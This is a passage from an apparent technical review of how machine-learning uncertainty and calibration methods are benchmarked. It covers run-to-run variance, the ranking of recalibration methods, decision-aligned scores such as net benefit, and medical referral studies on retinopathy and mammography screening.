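$$\text{MDD} = 0.84\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + v}$$

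Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much each method's score varies from one training set to another, and $v$ is the remaining uncertainty about the difference between their average scores. A standard normal variable has an 80% chance of being below 0.84.

On the artificial data with 50 training examples, the observed gap was 0.015, smaller than the minimum detectable difference of 0.021. Dropout was almost certainly better on average, but a single new comparison would have shown it ahead only 72% of the time. Averaging over eight training sets would raise this to about 95%, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions.

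In a companion paper, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how far one run can be from a method's average score. They again trained each method 50 times at each size, this time on six regression datasets. The worst cases involved single networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty:

| Dataset | Training examples at the worst point | Chance that one run is within 10% of the average |
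| --- | --- | --- |
| Kin8nm | 500 | 14.0% |
| Seoul bicycle rentals | 100 | 5.9% |
| Power use in Tetouan | 20 | about 0% |

On Kin8nm and the Seoul data, single runs became less reliable as the training set grew towards the worst point, and more reliable again after it. Deep ensembles had similar peaks, but Monte Carlo dropout did not. The likely cause is the training loss. For a true value $y$, a network that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ minimizes

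$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

The network can reduce its loss on a badly predicted example by raising $\sigma$ and leaving $\mu$ wrong. Once $\sigma$ is large, the example has little influence on $\mu$, so separate runs can reach quite different solutions.

A modified loss called β-NLL gives such examples more weight. With this loss, the variation between runs shrank steadily as the training set grew on the three datasets in the table. Training four times longer or restarting the network ten times helped only partly on Kin8nm. These results support the explanation and suggest that ensembles in the other paper might have ranked higher with a different loss.

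Zhan and colleagues found no such peaks on four classification datasets scored with the Brier score, so the regression results don't directly apply to image or sentiment benchmarks. The networks in both papers were also small, with two hidden layers.

### Ranking recalibration methods

Comparisons of recalibration methods have often used expected calibration error (ECE), which can improve even when a method makes the predictions worse. CalArena, the benchmark from Berta and colleagues, instead ranks methods by how much they lower the Brier score. Because the Brier score is a proper score, recalibration can lower it only by improving calibration, and raises it by discarding information in the predictions.

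On ImageNet, histogram binning, applied class by class with ten equally filled bins, reduced ECE by 2.8 percentage points on average. This was a larger reduction than four of the other eight methods achieved, but histogram binning also lowered accuracy by 74 points.

This is probably because each bin holds a tenth of the photographs, while only one ImageNet photograph in 1,000 shows a given class, such as goldfish. Even if the top bin for "goldfish" contains every goldfish, only 1% of its photographs are goldfish. The method replaces each probability with the frequency in its bin, so every confident "goldfish" prediction drops to about 1%. An average photograph is in the top bin for 100 classes, which then have almost the same probability, so the predictions barely distinguish between them.

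Binning also did badly on simpler tasks. In 832 experiments with two classes, it ranked first of 20 methods on ECE but last on the Brier score, behind leaving the model unchanged.

Berta and colleagues rank methods by win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats in an average experiment. A win rate doesn't show how much the best method helps, so the last column gives the largest average improvement in the Brier score by any method:

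| Predictions | Experiments | Leading methods by win rate | Largest improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older tabular models, two classes | 832 | spline, quadratic, beta | 0.0036 |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | spline, quadratic, beta | 0.0025 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | Platt scaling | 0.0348 |
| Older tabular models, more classes | 520 | structured matrix scaling | 0.0065 |
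| Newer tabular models, more classes | 84 | spline, structured matrix scaling, vector scaling | 0.0003 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | structured matrix scaling | 0.0517 |
| ImageNet | 8 | ensemble temperature scaling | 0.0042 |

Quadratic and beta calibration fit slightly more flexible curves than Platt scaling, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve of almost any shape. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. For the newer tabular models with more than two classes, the improvement of 0.0003 was smaller than its margin of error, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters much more for image classifiers, many of which start out badly calibrated.

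To illustrate the advantage of smooth corrections over binned ones, Berta and colleagues compare isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase to the data, with a variant that joins the steps with straight lines. The smoother variant had the better average Brier score on all four tabular benchmarks and on ImageNet, but ordinary isotonic regression did slightly better on the other two image benchmarks.

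The number of classes also affects the ranking. Spline calibration, applied to each class separately, won more often than structured matrix scaling on datasets with three classes, but less often once the comparison included datasets with four or more. Structured matrix scaling was too slow to run on ImageNet, where every class-by-class method except Platt scaling made the Brier score worse.

Ensemble temperature scaling averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones, and an even split across all classes. It won on ImageNet but came tenth by average improvement on the smaller image datasets. Even on ImageNet, it had only the third-best NLL, behind ordinary temperature scaling and a simplified version of structured matrix scaling.

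Berta and colleagues used fixed settings for every method, so some methods might rank higher with tuning.

### Which rankings have lasted?

The ranking that holds up best puts ensembles of separately trained networks above methods that sample around one solution, when both average the same number of predictions. It held across architectures in Ashukha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR and ImageNet, and it agrees with most of Ovadia and colleagues' findings under distribution shift. But the evidence comes mainly from image classifiers with plenty of training data. The ranking did not hold for text classifiers built on a shared pretrained model, or for the small regression datasets.

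Among recalibration methods, smooth corrections with few or well-controlled parameters consistently outperform binning when the whole probability vector matters. The ranking of the best smooth methods is much less settled. Binning can work better when only the confidence in the top answer matters, as in the top-versus-all results on ImageNet.

Rankings of network designs by calibration have been the least stable. Tao and colleagues compared thousands of designs, each trained separately on several datasets. A design's ECE rank on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted its rank on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets contain similar small photographs. It was unrelated to the rank on a reduced version of ImageNet, and negatively related among the 1,000 most accurate designs. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise found that rankings of uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 were poor predictors of their rankings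 on ImageNet. Developers therefore need to measure calibration on data similar to their own.

A sound comparison has to give readers enough information to rule out the problems above:

- **Tuning:** how the researchers chose each method's settings, and the scores before and after temperature scaling. All methods should get the same labelled examples for tuning.
- **Scores:** accuracy and at least one proper score alongside ECE, so that a method can't win by damaging the predictions.
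- **Cost:** the amount of training and the number of predictions that each method averages.
- **Variation:** the spread of scores over repeated runs. With little data, each run should use a newly drawn training set, because changing only the random seed leaves out much of the variation.
- **Range:** results on several datasets and, where data are scarce, at several training sizes.

Repeating every experiment 50 times would take too much computation for large networks. Zhan and colleagues suggest concentrating the repetitions at the training sizes where scores vary most. A few pilot runs at each size can roughly identify those sizes, though they may miss rare failures. In one of their experiments, a variational network that was otherwise fairly stable occasionally failed so badly that the typical error of a single run was more than five times the average score.

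## Does a better score lead to better decisions?

Benchmarks rank models by a score, but the people who use the models care about the consequences of the models' mistakes. For example, a doctor uses the predicted probability of a disease to decide whether to treat it. A better Brier score or ECE helps the patient only if it leads to a better decision.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose that missing a disease costs nine times as much as a false alarm. It is convenient to scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs $c = 0.1$, a missed disease costs $1 - c = 0.9$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a patient's risk is $p$, treating costs $(1-p)c$ on average and not treating costs $p(1-c)$. Treating is therefore cheaper if

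$$(1-p)\,c < p\,(1-c), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > c$$

For a patient with a true risk of 0.2, the average loss is 0.08 with treatment and 0.18 without it. The doctor should treat, although the patient is probably healthy. The doctor would make the right decision using a model that predicts 0.2, but not using one that predicts 0.05. Both predictions get the same accuracy score, because both are below 0.5 and count as "healthy".

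Other common scores can even favour the worse model. Take 300 patients in three groups of 100:

| True risk | Model X predicts | Model Y predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |

A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat one group with X and two groups with Y:

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
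| ECE | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Brier score, disease only | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| NLL | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| False alarms | 10 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 21 | 1 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 199 | 99 |

X has the better ECE, Brier score and NLL, but decisions based on it cost twice as much. Y's larger error doesn't change any decisions because 60% and 90% are both far above the threshold. X's error is smaller but puts predictions on the wrong side of the threshold.

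The F1 score also favours X, by 0.85 to 0.71. It is the harmonic mean of the share of treated patients who are ill and the share of ill patients who are treated. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) describes the same problem in a cancer detection scenario, where F1 was highest for a test with fewer false alarms, although missing a cancer can be fatal. The paper recommends net benefit, which is the number of cases found minus $c/(1-c)$ times the number of false alarms. Y has the higher net benefit, 100 against 89.

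### What costs does a score assume?

Calculating net benefit requires knowing $c$, but benchmark designers rarely know who will use the models. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) examines which costs the general-purpose scores assume. It calls a score decision-aligned with a family of decisions if some fixed weighting of those decisions gives an average cost that ranks models exactly as the score does, including ties.

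For decisions about whether to treat, the family consists of all values of $c$ between 0 and 1. An ill patient with a predicted risk of $f$ goes untreated at every threshold from $f$ to 1, at a cost of $1-c$. If every $c$ has a weight of 2, the weighted cost is

$$\int_f^1 2(1-c)\,dc = (1-f)^2$$

For a healthy patient, the same calculation gives $f^2$. These are the two possible values of the Brier score, so the Brier score weights all values of $c$ equally. With a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, the integral for the ill patient becomes $-\log f$, which is the NLL. Accuracy corresponds to putting all the weight on one value:

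| Score | Weight at c = 0.5 | Weight at c = 0.1 | Weight at c = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | all of it | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NLL | 4 | 11 | 101 |

Accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. The Brier score gives equal weight to cases where a false alarm is nine times worse than a missed disease and cases where a missed disease is nine times worse. NLL puts most weight on the extremes, where one kind of error does almost no harm and a doctor could treat everyone, or no one, without consulting a model. Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. That seems harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about how much harm each error does.

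No weighting of thresholds matches ECE. The loss from a decision about one patient depends only on that patient's prediction and outcome, but the prediction's effect on ECE also depends on the other patients in the bin. Suppose a model raises one patient's predicted risk from 12% to 18%. ECE falls if the bin's average prediction was too low and rises if it was too high, but the expected loss for that patient is the same in both cases. Schneider and colleagues also use this argument to rule out maximum calibration error and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

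They also considered choosing the best few items from a long list. None of the seven common scores they tested is aligned with this decision, because the scores count every prediction even though only the chosen items matter.

### Choosing the costs openly

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing a family of decisions and a plausible weighting, then using the average loss from those decisions as the score. For decisions about whether to treat, their weighting peaks at $c = 0.1$. About 90% of the weight lies between 0.03 and 0.36, where a missed case is 1.7 to 29 times as bad as a false alarm. The score is still proper.

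With this weighting, Y beats X. The two models lead to different decisions only if $c$ is between 0.05 and 0.2, where Y's decisions result in lower losses, or between 0.6 and 0.9, where X's do. The first range has 58% of the weight and the second has less than 0.1%.

To test the idea, the researchers trained ten kinds of model, from logistic regression to deep ensembles, on five small datasets. They compared each score's ranking of the models with the ranking by decision cost, using Kendall's τ, a kind of rank correlation. These are medians over 100 repetitions:

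| Dataset | New score | NLL | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Ionosphere | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Mushroom | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Sonar | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The new score did best on every dataset, but its lead over NLL and the Brier score was modest. The lead was also partly due to the test's design, which drew costs from the same weighting as the score. When the researchers drew the costs from very different weightings, including one that peaked at $c = 0.9$, the new score did slightly worse but was still among the best. Their score for choosing the top few items was less reliable, with a τ of 1.00 on the mushroom data but −0.11 on the ionosphere data.

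Three case studies used real financial returns. In one, a wind farm operator sells electricity a day ahead, pays a penalty if the output differs from the bid, and therefore bids only when the forecast is certain enough. The two new scores had a median τ of 0.16, compared with −0.16 for NLL and −0.24 for ECE. Schneider and colleagues call this alignment stable and positive, but it was negative in more than 5% of the resampled datasets. On credit approval, the new score for yes-or-no decisions aligned best with profit. On peer-to-peer lending, the new score for choosing a few items came second.

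Each of these scores covers only one family of decisions, and a researcher could choose a weighting that favours a particular method. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend stating the weighting and reporting at least two such scores alongside the usual ones.

### The case for calibration

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes a strong case for calibration by showing that anyone who wants to maximize a payoff can safely take a calibrated model's probabilities at face value. For example, among the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a risk of $f$, a share $f$ are ill, so treating those with $f > c$ is the best rule that uses only the prediction. This holds for every threshold $c$, so the developer doesn't need to know the costs that determine it.

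Small calibration errors also do limited harm. Suppose a model predicts $f$ for a group whose true rate of disease is $q$. The doctor makes the wrong decision only if $c$ lies between $f$ and $q$, and the extra loss is then $|q - c|$, which can't exceed $|q - f|$. The average loss from trusting the model is therefore at most its true calibration error. The loss is 0.033 for X, which has a calibration error of 0.05, and 0 for Y, which has a calibration error of 0.10.

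*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) summarizes more general results of this kind, including one about Calibration Decision Loss, the most that any user with a bounded payoff could gain from recalibration of the model.

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that measures which put a limit on the harm don't show which of two models is more useful, because they compare a model with a recalibrated version of itself. For example, a model that gives all 300 patients a risk of 37% is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who trusts it will treat everyone. This causes 189 false alarms and does almost twice as much harm as using the miscalibrated Y.

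The theory also assumes that people act on probabilities as the formula recommends. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this with non-experts in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* and found that calibration alone was not enough to align participants' decisions with a model's predictions. The correlation between decisions and predictions increased when the researchers also adjusted the displayed probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Participants did not report trusting the adjusted model more.

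### Sending uncertain eye scans to a doctor

Two benchmarks test uncertainty estimates through a medical decision. Both use photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. Specialists graded each image from 0 (no disease) to 4. The model predicts whether the grade is 2 or higher, the threshold at which international guidelines recommend seeing an eye doctor. About 19% of the test images meet this threshold.

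In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained models on 35,126 images from EyePACS, an American collection, with 20% set aside for tuning. The benchmark is a form of selective prediction in which the model refers a fixed share of the test images, those with the highest entropy, to a doctor and is scored on the rest. They repeated the test on APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients and cameras.

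Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the benchmark with more methods and a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters as the earlier network. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the remaining images when the model refers half of them:

| Method | Filos and colleagues, US | Filos and colleagues, India | Band and colleagues, US | Band and colleagues, India |
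| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 86.1 | 77.5 | 95.9 | 87.6 |
| Variational network | 88.1 | 81.1 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 89.9 | 84.3 | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3 | 84.1 | 97.4 | 88.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 92.4 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 88.0 |

Dropout did best on the American images in both studies. This differs from the results on standard image sets, where averaging many dropout predictions did little better than using one ordinary network. It also reverses an earlier ranking on the small UCI regression datasets, which put variational networks near the top and dropout second to last. Filos and colleagues conclude that researchers had tuned some methods too closely to the UCI data.

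The retinal rankings are not stable either. On the Indian images, the ensemble of dropout networks was the best method in the first study and one of the worst in the second. Variational networks, which Ovadia and colleagues could not get to work well on ImageNet, did well in the second study. An ensemble of three of them was right on 93.7% of the remaining Indian images, more than any other method. The two studies used different networks and image processing, so the cause of the change is unclear.

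Band and colleagues also found that a model can score well on a standard medical measure and still estimate its uncertainty poorly. AUROC for separating diseased from healthy eyes was higher on the Indian images than on the American ones. Nearly all the methods met the British health service's standard for automated diagnosis on the Indian images, while only the dropout methods met it on the American ones. But when the ensemble of dropout networks referred the 70% of Indian images it was least sure about, its AUROC on the rest fell from 94% to 62%.

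Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, using the uncertainty estimates to refer images was no better than referring them at random. But referring half of the Indian images raised accuracy for all twelve methods, though only by 0.4 points for the ensemble of dropout networks. Both results can occur together if one class is rare among the images that aren't referred and the model confidently misclassifies many images of that class.

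A change in disease severity did less harm. Band and colleagues trained networks on images with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks referred more images, and the dropout network reached 100% after referring about half of them. The ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. It also confidently classified some severe cases as healthy, so it would not have referred them to a doctor.

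The referral rule also implicitly assumes that both errors are equally bad, because ranking by entropy sends the doctor the images with predicted risks closest to 50%. Suppose instead that $c = 0.1$, that a referral has a loss of 0.02, and that the doctor is always right. Referral is then worthwhile if acting on the prediction has an expected loss above 0.02, which holds for risks between about 2% and 80%. A patient at 5% should therefore see the doctor, while one at 85% can go straight to treatment, but ranking by entropy would refer the patient at 85% first.

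### Scoring the model and the doctor together

Accuracy on the remaining images also doesn't measure how well doctors do on the referred ones. In Band and colleagues' test on American images, the dropout network was right on 90.9% of all images and 97.4% of the half it kept, so it would have been right on 84.4% of the half it referred. Referral improves overall accuracy only if doctors are right on more than 84.4% of those images, some of which may be hard for them too.

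Research on learning to defer addresses this by training a model to predict whether it or a human expert is more likely to be right. Its benchmarks often simplify how people behave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) builds three "experts" from the human votes in CIFAR-10H, but adds noise until they are right only about 44% of the time, far less often than people are on these photographs. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), most methods also assume the expert doesn't change, although people tire over a day's work. The paper's method tracks the expert's recent record, which improved the combined results of model and expert on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech.

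*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses artificial data to show that even a perfect choice between model and expert can waste information. Suppose the answer depends on two coin flips, and the model has access to one and the expert to the other. Each has to guess the other flip, so each is right half of the time. Choosing the one that is right whenever either is gives 75% accuracy, whereas combining their information gives 100%.

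Breast cancer screening provides the most realistic tests. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated referral on past mammograms, including 4,463 with cancer. When the AI system read every mammogram alone, it found fewer cancers than a radiologist and raised more false alarms. When it decided only the 63% of cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 2.6 percentage points higher than for the radiologist alone, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 1 point higher.

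In 2025, a Dutch team tested a similar rule on 41,469 past mammograms. The AI system decided alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 38%, while rates of cancer detection and recall for further tests stayed similar (Applied Radiology, *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy*, 2025). The data contained only 366 cancers (The ASCO Post, *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*), so a small drop in detection would have been hard to notice.

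The largest deployment is PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme that covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how the system marked mammograms as normal or suspicious only when it was confident, and otherwise gave no prediction. The review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than without it, and recalled fewer women. The study was not a randomized trial, so part of the difference may come from which mammograms the radiologists read with AI.

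A threshold that works on past data may not work in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in the British health service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, and raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the new mammograms differed from the old ones.
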